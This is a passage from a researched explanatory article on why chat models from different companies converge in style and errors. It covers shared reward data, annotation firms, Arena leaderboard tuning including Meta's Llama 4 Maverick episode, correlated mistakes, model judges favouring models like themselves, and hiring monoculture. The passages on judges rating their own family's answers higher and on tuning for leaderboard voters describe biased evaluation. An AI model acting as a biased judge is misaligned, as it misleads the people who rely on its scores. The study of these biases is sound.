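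These experiments used small models and one-word answers, so longer answers could require a different amount of data. They still give another reason to pay attention to Qwen's role in other developers' training, because a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen could pass on preferences from Qwen's pretraining even if the developer used its own base model, prompts and human judgments.

### Annotation firms and their instructions

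Developers of closed models still buy human judgments. Wang and colleagues cite job advertisements and vendors as evidence that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI hire specialists to label data, either directly or through other firms. For HelpSteer3, NVIDIA used Scale AI for general, science and coding prompts and a firm called Translated for prompts in other languages. More than 6,400 people in 77 countries or regions took part.

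With many annotators, one person's fondness for a particular word would have almost no effect. A shared influence is more likely to come from tastes that many annotators have in common, or from how a firm selects and trains them.

In a possible example from HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators often judged one answer clearly better, while Translated's more often called one only slightly better. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger judgments, and that Translated's multilingual prompts may have been easier, leaving less difference between good and bad answers. The two firms never judged the same prompts, so the data can't separate these explanations.

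The instructions annotators receive could matter more than the choice of firm. Annotators for the first version of the HelpSteer dataset, described in *HelpSteer* (2023), rated answers for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), the highest helpfulness rating goes to an answer "completely aligned with the spirit of what the prompt was asking for". A metaphor about a river can get full marks on all five ratings. None of them measures creativity, which an older dataset, Open Assistant, did include.

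Even an annotator who wanted to reward originality would have trouble doing so. Someone comparing two metaphors for time, a river and a thief, cannot know that the model would write about a river nine times out of ten. Choosing the river may be reasonable each time, and the lack of variety is visible only across many answers. Any company that collects judgments one pair at a time has this problem, whichever annotation firm it hires.

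Annotation firms also sell tasks for reinforcement learning. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes training NVIDIA's model separately on each of five datasets from Surge AI. On one test of office work, the original model opened neither the inbox nor Slack in 74.3% of tasks. After training on Surge AI's tool-use tasks, the figure fell to 41.2%. If several companies bought the same tasks, their models might all learn to check messages more often. But checking messages helps with the work, and the experiment doesn't show that such datasets affect a model's choice of metaphor.

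### Did annotators teach models to "delve"?

Chat models use words such as "delve" far more than most people do. Some writers have suggested that the models picked up these words from annotators, many of whom live in African and Asian countries where English is widely used. Juzek and Ward (2025) tested part of this idea in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*.

Juzek and Ward first had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B, the base model and the finished assistant, continue 9,853 half-finished medical abstracts. The assistant used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. For "underscore", the figures were 124.9 and 4.3. They consider preference training the most likely cause, but the assistant had also gone through supervised fine-tuning. In Olmo 3.1 32B, "serendipity" first became common at that stage, so fine-tuning could also explain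 some of the increases in Llama.

They then created 30 pairs of abstracts with similar content and length, in which one version had more of the words that the assistant favoured. They recruited 400 people, about 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. After removing careless responses, they had 4,039 ratings, 52.4% of which favoured the version with more of those words.

This preference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than Juzek and Ward suggest. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis accounts for repeated ratings by the same person, but it tests whether the share differs from zero instead of from 50%, the share expected if there were no preference. The figures they report imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points and a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes 50%.

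A preference of 52.4% would also be too weak to explain the largest changes. With β at 0.1, it would multiply the odds of the preferred version by about 2.6, but the use of "nuanced" rose more than 80-fold. People tended to reject the abstracts with "nuanced", choosing them only 46.6% of the time. A reward model could exaggerate a slight preference for a word, but something else would have to cause it to favour a word that annotators dislike.

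Juzek and Ward excluded abstracts containing "delve" or 20 other well-known "AI words" from the experiment, because many readers have turned against these words. In their earlier *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), they had found signs that people treat "delve" differently from other overused words. They also had the impression that ChatGPT and Llama overuse many of the same words, but said this needed a systematic study. So it remains unproven that annotators caused the overuse, let alone at more than one company.

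### An experiment that could settle it

Nobody appears to have isolated how much shared judgments contribute to the similarity between different companies' chat models. Qiu and colleagues' comparison of Olmo and Tülu included no models trained on separate judgments. Christian and colleagues kept the data identical and varied the base model, but they compared reward models, not the chat models trained with them.

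A proper test would take base models from two companies and train two copies of each, one on judgments from one group of annotators and the other on judgments from a second group that shared no people, firm or instructions with the first. The prompts and the amount of training would stay the same. If models with different bases were more alike when trained on the same judgments than on different ones, the shared judgments would be the cause. If they were equally alike, a better explanation would be the tastes that annotators share in general, or preference training itself.

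Part of this test would need very little new training. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on two datasets that don't overlap, and published the results. Other researchers could check whether a Llama reward model agrees more with a Gemma model trained on the same dataset than with a Gemma model trained on the other dataset. Training the chat models would take more computing, but the main preference stage for the smaller Apertus 1.5 model took less than 12 hours on 24 machines.

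## Leaderboards and common evaluation targets

Two companies that share no training text, reward model or annotators may still compete on the same public leaderboard. Developers usually train several versions of a model before they release one. If each company releases the version that the leaderboard's voters like best, their models could become more alike in whatever pleases those voters.

A developer can train several versions of a model by any method and use a score to select the best one. It can also train on the score, or on the prompts and votes that produced it, which changes the model's weights. Selection can only keep habits that at least one version already has, while training on the score can add new ones.

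Selecting models by score can also change them without making them much more alike. Suppose two developers each train ten versions of a model and release the one with the highest score. The versions' replies average 400 words, with a standard deviation of 100 between versions, and length has a 0.3 correlation with score. The highest of ten scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so each developer's winning version would average about 46 words longer than a typical one (0.3 × 1.54 × 100). But the standard deviation among winning versions would still be about 97 words, so the two released models would differ in length almost as much as before. If length alone decided the score, winners would average 154 words longer and the standard deviation would fall to 59.

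The effect could build up over many releases, especially for a feature with a natural limit. For example, once every model uses a list wherever one fits, their use of lists can differ very little.

### How votes become a ranking

The best-known public score comes from Arena, which began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later renamed LMArena. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes how a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one before the site reveals their names. Arena then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, much as developers do with annotators' choices. This lets it rank two models that were never paired, using their results against the same opponents. The scores work like chess ratings, so a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of the votes between them.

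In August 2024, LMSYS, the group that ran the site, tried to separate style from substance. *Does style matter?* (2024) describes its method, called style control. For each vote, the researchers divided the difference between the two answers' lengths by their combined length. A 20-token gap therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. They did the same for the numbers of lists, headers and bold passages, then estimated how much each difference affected votes after allowing for the models' strength.

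| Feature | Effect with all four features included | Effect with length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | – |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

If these effects are per standard deviation, as the researchers' scaling suggests, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of the votes. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win only about 51%. Voters seemed to like lists mostly because they preferred long answers, which tend to contain more lists.

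When LMSYS controlled for style in Arena's rankings, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But LMSYS warns that the analysis is observational. Longer answers may win because they explain more, in which case a developer who only added padding would gain nothing. The economist Caoui estimates from Arena's data that greater intelligence accounts for 61% of what the average user gained from better models, and 71% for coding. The remaining share is substantial, but it isn't necessarily due to style.

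LMArena later extended its style controls to emoji and sentiment, after noticing that newer models seemed more emotionally expressive (LMArena, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*). LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena* lists the style-controlled ranking as the default view in October 2026. Long answers should therefore help a model less in the official ranking than they did in 2024, although a model trained on the raw votes would still learn any preference for length they contain.

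### Testing many versions in private

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some developers tested many anonymous versions of their models at once and could keep the results private. They counted 27 such versions from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories tested between January and March 2025.

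To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of their Aya-Vision-8B model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1097 and 1059. The researchers also simulated the advantage, but their paper reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another.

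Arena replied that the identical copies' scores were within the expected margin of error, and that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. It estimated that testing 50 versions adds about 11 points after 3,000 votes, or less than two percentage points in win rate, and that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since Arena runs the leaderboard and several of the critics worked at Cohere, which competes on it.

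This dispute is mostly about luck, which matters for fairness but can't make models alike. Choosing among versions can make models alike only if the versions really differ, and Arena's defence supports the hypothesis on this point. Arena argues that testing helps developers find their best models and that lasting gains come from real improvements. The best models here are the ones Arena's visitors like most, so a company that tests 27 versions has more chances to find one that suits their taste.

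### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In its April 2025 launch post for Llama 4 Maverick, Meta advertised "an experimental chat version scoring ELO of 1417 on LMArena", but it released a different model for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

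LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the votes with the answers. The experimental model's answers were longer, had more formatting and often used emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Meta told The Verge that the model was one of several it was testing and was optimized for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* says the site's rules did not specifically forbid customized models. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* reports that the downloadable version later entered the ranking in 32nd place.

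Meta tuned a model for human preference, and it had the kind of style that LMSYS had found voters favour. But Meta released a different model, so the tuning can't have made the downloadable Llama more like its rivals. Arena has since tightened its rules. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, last updated in April 2026, requires a developer that wants a model ranked before general release to confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. The ranking therefore better reflects what the public gets, but any tuning for voters in such a model will also reach the public. The requirement doesn't cover the unreleased versions that developers test anonymously.

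### Training on the leaderboard's data

Developers can get training material as well as scores from Arena. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to that model. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. Arena puts the share of open models at 40.9%.

Each vote involves two models, so the same prompt often goes to two companies. Prompts also recur, and 7.3% of those that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. Companies may therefore have many of the same prompts without exchanging data, although, as with public datasets, having the same prompts doesn't by itself give models the same preferences.

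Singh and colleagues tested the value of this data by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model in three ways, with the same amount of training each time. They then used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult prompts from Arena's visitors.

| Share of training data from Arena | Win rate against Llama 3.1 8B | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
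| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate against Llama without improving general knowledge. Arena objects that the result is weak evidence about its own leaderboard, because a model judged the answers instead of people. The experiment also didn't measure whether the trained models became more like other companies' models. The win rate doesn't show this, because a model can win half of its comparisons with Llama and still answer very differently.

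### When a model is the judge

The test in that experiment, Arena-Hard, is one of several that use a language model instead of human voters to judge answers. An older one, AlpacaEval, has the judge compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Arena needs at least 1,000 votes to rate a model, but a language model can compare thousands of answers without waiting for visitors. A developer can therefore test far more versions of a model, or use the judge's judgments directly in training. In 2024, Arena wrote that developers optimize most language models with a judge or reward model that stands in for human preference.

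Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's, but its judge and Arena's voters could both rank strong models above weak ones and still prefer different styles. AlpacaEval's designers had to add a correction for length. *Style Over Substance*, by Wu and Aji, found that human and model judges rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical.

Model judges could also affect which ideas appear in models' answers. Parikh cites earlier work in which model judges and reward models preferred modal answers, the most common ones in a pool. A popular judge with a slight preference for the river metaphor would have the same effect as a shared reward model. Model judges seem more likely than human voting to produce shared ideas as well as shared formatting. The effect would be weaker if developers used judges with different preferences, but closed developers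 seldom say which judges they use.

### Which scores matter in late 2026

Arena remains very influential. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite its rankings when they launch models, and that its only crowdsourced competitor closed in March. Angelopoulos's *$100M in eight months* reports that visitors had cast more than 82 million votes by June. Arena also sells developers evaluations that include samples of the underlying feedback (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Paying customers can therefore study what voters like in more detail than the public ranking shows.

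Arena no longer ranks models only by votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records the June launch of a ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools. The ranking counts signals such as whether users download the resulting files, ask for another attempt or have to correct the model. Since October, a language model has also judged whether an agent's commands failed, and why. Bold text or a cheerful tone does little to raise an agent's score. If developers aim for these scores, their models may become more alike in how they carry out tasks, with little effect on how they write about time.

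It is too early to tell whether models' writing style has changed as a result. LMArena's remark about more expressive models predates the agent ranking, and most models in the similarity studies came out before June. Nobody seems to have compared the style of developers' models before and after either this change or the switch to style control.

### Comparing the hypothesis with the trends

Qiu and colleagues' figures in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* show that models became more alike in their use of lists but moved further apart in length. Differences in their use of headers showed no clear change. This pattern doesn't fit well with the idea that voters' taste drove the convergence. If it had, models should have converged mainly in length, which affected votes about eight times as much as lists did, and little in features that voters ignore.

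The mismatch isn't decisive. Qiu and colleagues measured length in characters, so if all models doubled the length of their answers, the distance between them would double too, even though their relative lengths stayed the same. Style control may also have removed some of the reward for length halfway through the period. The trend comes from fairly small open models, whose developers may care less about Arena than Google or OpenAI do. The researchers say their trends can't be attributed to any single factor.

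Some shared habits clearly don't come from leaderboards alone. In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), all 13 models overused "However" at the start of sentences, by an average of 332%. One of them was Pythia-410M, a base model, so no developer had tuned it for votes. Leaderboards might still strengthen the habit in chat models. Common answers such as "oak" also can't come from leaderboards alone, because base models already tend to rank them first.

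No study has yet shown that a leaderboard caused models from different companies to become more alike. Meta's experimental model is evidence that a company will tune for human preference, and Singh and colleagues showed that Arena data can improve a judge's ratings of a model, but neither case included a comparison with other companies' models. Arena's existing records could bring researchers much closer to an answer. For each company that tested several versions in private, they could check whether the released version was closer to rivals' models than the withdrawn versions were. If the released versions were no closer, selection by votes would be an unlikely cause of the similarity.

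## Shared mistakes on questions with a right answer

When questions have an answer key, researchers can set aside the cases where two models agree because both are right and look only at shared mistakes. If both name Lyon as the capital of France, something other than the truth must explain why they agree. Shared mistakes also do more obvious harm than shared metaphors, since someone who checks one model's answer against another's may get the same mistake twice.

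### Agreement when both models are wrong

The simplest measure takes only the questions that both models got wrong and counts how often they gave the same wrong answer:

P(A = B | A ≠ Y, B ≠ Y)

A question with k options and one right answer has k − 1 wrong options. If two models both answer wrongly, and each is equally likely to pick any wrong option independently of the other, their answers will match 1/(k − 1) of the time. That is 33% for four options and 11% for ten.

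Suppose two models each get 80% of 1,000 four-option questions right. The table shows three ways their answers could be related.

| | Unrelated mistakes | Same wrong options | Same wrong options, and often the same questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 640 | 640 | 720 |
| Only one right | 320 | 320 | 160 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 13 | 24 | 72 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 27 | 16 | 48 |
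| Agreement on all questions | 65% | 66% | 79% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 33% | 60% | 60% |

Overall agreement is almost the same in the first two cases, although the models' mistakes are far more alike in the second. In the last two cases, the models agree equally often when both are wrong, but in the last case both are wrong on the same question three times as often.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) applied this measure to answers from two public leaderboards, both based on the MMLU knowledge test. On Stanford's HELM, with 71 models and 14,042 four-option questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions that mostly had ten options, they did so 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% expected by chance. Nearly every pair agreed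 more often than expected by chance.

In one unusually close pair, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra-X-V3, both models were wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions, or roughly 3,000, and they gave different answers on only about four of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public link between the two. Models trained separately would be very unlikely to match this closely, so the company name on a model may not reliably indicate its origins.

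The researchers also estimated how much various features of a pair add to its agreement on errors.

| Feature of the pair | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Same company | +2.2 points | +6.6 points |
| Same base architecture | – | +7.6 points |
| Both one standard deviation more accurate than average | +13.6 points | +5.0 points |

On HELM, which mostly covers models from larger companies, accuracy mattered far more than a shared developer in how often two models agreed. Model family mattered more on Hugging Face, where many entries are adaptations of the same few models. Accuracy also had an effect there only among the better models, since two models one standard deviation below average in accuracy agreed about as often as two average ones.

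In a third dataset, 20 models scored how well CVs fitted job descriptions, and Kim and colleagues compared the scores with their own ratings. For a typical pair of models from different companies, the deviations from those ratings correlated at about 0.65. This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes, because any oddity in the human ratings would count as an error by every model.

### Why better models might err more alike

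Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that also takes account of how often models fail together. They call it CAPA, for chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models would reach. If their accuracies are a and b, it is

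ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) / (k − 1)

For two models that are each 80% accurate on four-option questions, that comes to 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The three cases in the first table then score 0, 0.03 and 0.40. When the models' probabilities are available, CAPA uses them instead of the final choices, so two models that narrowly prefer different options don't look completely different.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, especially among models trained to follow instructions. This supports Kim and colleagues' finding, but the two studies aren't fully independent because both used the same Hugging Face leaderboard.

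Much newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models judge which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For five small open models, which were right 66% of the time, the correlation was 0.20. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of comparisons, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

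Choosing models from different companies did little to reduce shared errors. Among six leading models, pairs from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 for pairs of Google's Gemini models. Pairing a leading model with a small open one lowered the correlation to 0.07, but the small model was wrong much more often.

Accurate models might share errors because the questions they still get wrong are the hard ones. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty and the correlation barely changed, but they measured difficulty by how the small models did, and the questions that are hard for a small model may not be the ones that are hard for Claude Opus 5. Their second dataset, on the safety of answers, is better evidence against this explanation. The three leading judges were right only 71% of the time there, yet their errors had a correlation of 0.60.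 They may share an idea of what is safe that differs from the human annotators'.

### Faulty keys and tempting options

Some shared mistakes may be correct answers that were marked wrong. If the answer key has an error, every model that knows the right answer will give that same answer and be marked wrong. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) reports that reviewers flagged errors in 6.25% of the 5,984 MMLU questions that the paper could match to their review.

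Errors in the answer key distort the results most for the best models, which make few other errors. If 3% of the labels in Hossain and colleagues' first test were wrong and the judges' remaining errors were unrelated, two judges with measured error rates of 8% would still show a correlation of about 0.36, well over half of the 0.56 in the study. The researchers found little change when they randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels, but they checked this only for the small open models, where a few bad labels matter least.

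Some evidence suggests that faulty answer keys aren't the main cause of shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had models estimate quantities without multiple-choice options. Different models' errors had a correlation of 0.59, and removing the 5.5% of questions with suspect answers changed the average error per question by only 5.3%. These models were also small, so the same check on the strongest models would be more informative.

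A sound question can also have one wrong option that is much more tempting than the others, which makes the chance level of 1/(k − 1) too low. Habits such as preferring the letter A can raise agreement too, although Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, traced most of that effect across 24 models to one very small model. Researchers can allow for such habits by shuffling each model's answers among the questions. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), pairs of models that read images chose the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 26% to 27% after shuffling.

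Shuffling doesn't remove the effect of tempting wrong options. Someone checking whether two models learned from the same source should discount the shared mistakes these options cause, because unrelated students also fall for the same trick questions. But those mistakes still matter to someone who wants a second opinion, because the second model will make the same ones.

### Predicting shared mistakes from open-ended answers

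In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tested whether models that give similar replies to open-ended prompts also tend to make the same mistakes on questions with a right answer. They gave 100 prompts from Infinity-Chat to 38 models, collecting 50 replies per prompt from each model, and then ran the same models on ten benchmarks with right answers.

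To compare replies, they used a file compressor, which saves space by exploiting repeated patterns. If C(x) is the compressed length of reply x, and xy is the two replies joined together, the distance between them is

[C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))] / max(C(x), C(y))

Two replies that compress to 400 bytes each and 640 bytes together have a distance of 0.6. The researchers also scrambled the order of the bytes in each reply, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the scrambled versions. The remainder reflects the order of the text rather than which characters it contains.

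Pairs of models further apart on this measure shared fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.216 after adjusting for accuracy and embedding distance. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, but clearly different from zero on only four. It is small, accounting for about 5% of the variation in rank (0.216²), and it depends on the scrambling step. Without that step, and adjusting only for accuracy, pairs further apart shared slightly more wrong answers.

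Tieman and Markou interpret the measure as a sign that models differ in how they generate text. It could also reflect habits of style, and they acknowledge that it doesn't reveal a model's internal computation.

The result for embeddings may matter more here, because the similarity scores in *Artificial Hivemind* are based on embeddings. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy, embedding distance had almost no relationship with shared errors (−0.019), so those scores are a poor guide to which models make the same mistakes.

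### Judges that favour similar models

Shared mistakes can make a model's score too high when another model grades it. For example, a judge that answers 80% of questions correctly might grade a model that answers 60% correctly, with both right on 58% of the questions and both wrong on 18%. If they give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both miss, the judge will mark 58% + 10.8% = 68.8% of the model's answers as correct, rather than 60%.

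Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model's answers as the key for grading the others. The models used as judges overrated weaker models, especially those from the same company. They underrated stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when its own answer to the question is wrong.

Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark written answers from 39 models without the answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Llama scored 51% and Qwen2.5-7B scored 41%. Every judge gave higher scores to models with which it had a higher CAPA, and the partial correlations were still 0.35 to 0.65 after adjusting for accuracy. Shared mistakes could produce this pattern without any preference for similar models' answers, since a judge that gives Lyon as the capital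 of France will accept Lyon from any model.

Judges also favour answers from their own model family on prompts where taste matters more. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compared how each of four model families fared with a judge from its own family and with the other judges. Each family did 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points better with its own family's judge, even though no judge rated its own answers. Text from their own family was easier for judges to predict, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The evidence on particular families is mixed, as *Play Favorites* (2025) found such a bias in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama judges.

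### Hiring and algorithmic monoculture

If many employers screen applicants with the same system, they all make its mistakes. This reliance on one system is called algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farms that all plant one crop and can lose it to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that a shared system can lead to worse hiring overall, even under ordinary conditions with a system that is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters.

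Suppose two firms, in random order, each hire one of three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each firm's recruiters rank the good applicant first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. An algorithm ranks the good applicant first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire the top two people on the same list, so one of them hires the good applicant 85% of the time.

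If both firms use recruiters, the firm that goes first hires the good applicant 60% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm's separate list ranks the good applicant above the other remaining one 70% of the time. One of the two firms therefore hires the good applicant 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 88% of the time. The next table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good applicant.

| This firm uses | Other firm uses recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
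|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it, and each ends up with 42.5% instead of 44%. The paradox disappears if the algorithm is accurate enough. If it ranked the good applicant first 80% of the time and second 10% of the time, the shared list would succeed 90% of the time.

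Applicants face a different risk, that the same person will be rejected everywhere. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) measures this by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems failed people independently. If three employers each reject half of all applicants, and their decisions are independent, all three will reject 12.5% of applicants. If all three actually reject 25%, the ratio is 2.

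In one set of experiments, systems trained on the same examples usually failed the same people more often than systems trained on separate samples. Sharing a pretrained model had mixed effects. For example, image classifiers built on the pretrained model CLIP had fewer failures in common than classifiers trained from scratch.

Kim and colleagues simulated hiring with the 20 models that had scored CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview (0.75²⁰). About 20% got none when the firms used a mixture of models, and 75% would get none if all the firms used the same one. The comparison with random ranking could greatly overstate the effect of shared mistakes, though, because some applicants may have been poor fits whom competent recruiters would also have turned down.

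The results changed when each firm had only one job to fill. Firms made the best hires when they used the latest model from each of five companies. These models' errors were more correlated than those of a random selection, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. Applicants who found jobs did best when every firm used the same model, because those it rated highly could choose among many offers.

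Post-training may make rejection by every model more common. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had open models from ten developers choose between pairs of invented applicants. The share of applicants excluded by every model rose from 5.6% for base models to 17.3% after post-training. Much of the added agreement probably reflects better judgment, since the post-trained models gave more weight to skills and qualifications. But eight of the ten became less likely to choose older applicants, and the exclusion rate ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% across demographic groups.

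*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026), by Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, examines about 4 million real job applications that went through one vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% got a negative recommendation for all ten, which is more than independent decisions would produce. In an earlier study of 108 large American firms, but without this shared vendor, rejections closely matched what independent decisions would produce. The pymetrics systems scored people on online games and all came from one company, so the result can't show how often language models from separate companies would reject the same person.

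## What is gained by combining models from different developers

Several models can vote on an answer, debate it, or each write a reply for another model to merge. A program can also average their numerical estimates. None of these methods can correct a mistake that all the models make. Since models from different companies share many mistakes, the gain is usually smaller than one would expect from the number of models, and asking the best model several times may work just as well.

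### How many independent votes a panel is worth

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about juries that vote on a question with two possible answers. It assumes that every juror is right with the same probability p and that, given the right answer, the votes are independent. If p is above one half, adding jurors makes the majority more likely to be right, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. If p is below one half, adding jurors makes the majority less likely to be right.

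If three independent voters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. With five such voters, it is right 94.2% of the time. If the five are each right only 40% of the time, their majority vote is right 31.7% of the time.

Shared mistakes limit how much combining models can improve accuracy. Suppose every model gets the same 10% of questions wrong, their mistakes on the rest are independent, and each model is right 80% of the time overall. A majority vote of five models is then right 89.0% of the time, and adding more models cannot raise accuracy above 90%.

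For averages, a short derivation shows how much correlation costs. Suppose n models estimate the same quantity, each with an average error of zero and an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. The variance of the average error is

[nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = σ²[1 + (n − 1)r] / n

With m independent models it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

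m = n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

Five models with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 5/(1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent models. Adding more models raises this number only toward a limit of 1/0.6, so even a thousand are equivalent to fewer than 1.7.

| Correlation of errors | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
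| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

The formula is exact for averages of estimates with equal variances, but it is only a rough guide for votes. In the example where 10% of questions fool every model, any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.44, so by the formula five models are equivalent to 1.8 independent ones. Yet their majority was right 89.0% of the time, nearly as often as the majority of three independent models. The accuracy of a five-model vote depends on how often at least three models are wrong together, which correlations between pairs don't determine.

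Researchers have mostly applied the formula to panels of model judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine judges, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Larger panels add little. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) gave 32 models three sets of 1,000 language questions, such as whether one sentence follows from another. The panel was worth only 1.97 to 2.23 independent votes. Its mix of answers matched that of 100 people per question about as well as the answers of two to four randomly chosen people would. The researchers estimate that adding more judges of the same kind would hardly improve the match.

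A panel can still improve accuracy when its effective number of votes is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labelling products for online shops, used 21 judges, each a different combination of model and prompt. Together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes, but the panel was still more accurate than any single judge. The correlation between judges' errors was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt.

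A high effective number of independent judges doesn't make a panel good. Hossain and colleagues found that ten judges with openly available weights were worth 3.51 independent judges, more than the 32 judges were. But a judge that guesses at random also raises the effective number, because its errors are unrelated to those of the other judges.

### Quality and variety

Early results favoured mixing models. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) compared a single large judge with a panel of smaller models from different families. The panel did better across six datasets and cost less than a seventh as much. This shows that several small judges can replace a large one, but it doesn't show that they have to come from different families.

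*Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (2024) applied the idea to written answers. Several models each answer a prompt, and another model, the aggregator, reads their answers and writes a combined one. The process can run through several layers. With three layers, a mixture of open models had a win rate of 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, higher than GPT-4o's. The benchmark uses GPT-4 as both judge and reference model.

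A mixture of six models also uses far more computing than a single answer, so the extra answers could have helped even without the variety. In *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this by comparing a two-layer mixture of six models with six answers from the strongest of them, WizardLM-2, using the same aggregator for both.

| Method | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|
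| One answer from WizardLM-2 | 53.1% |
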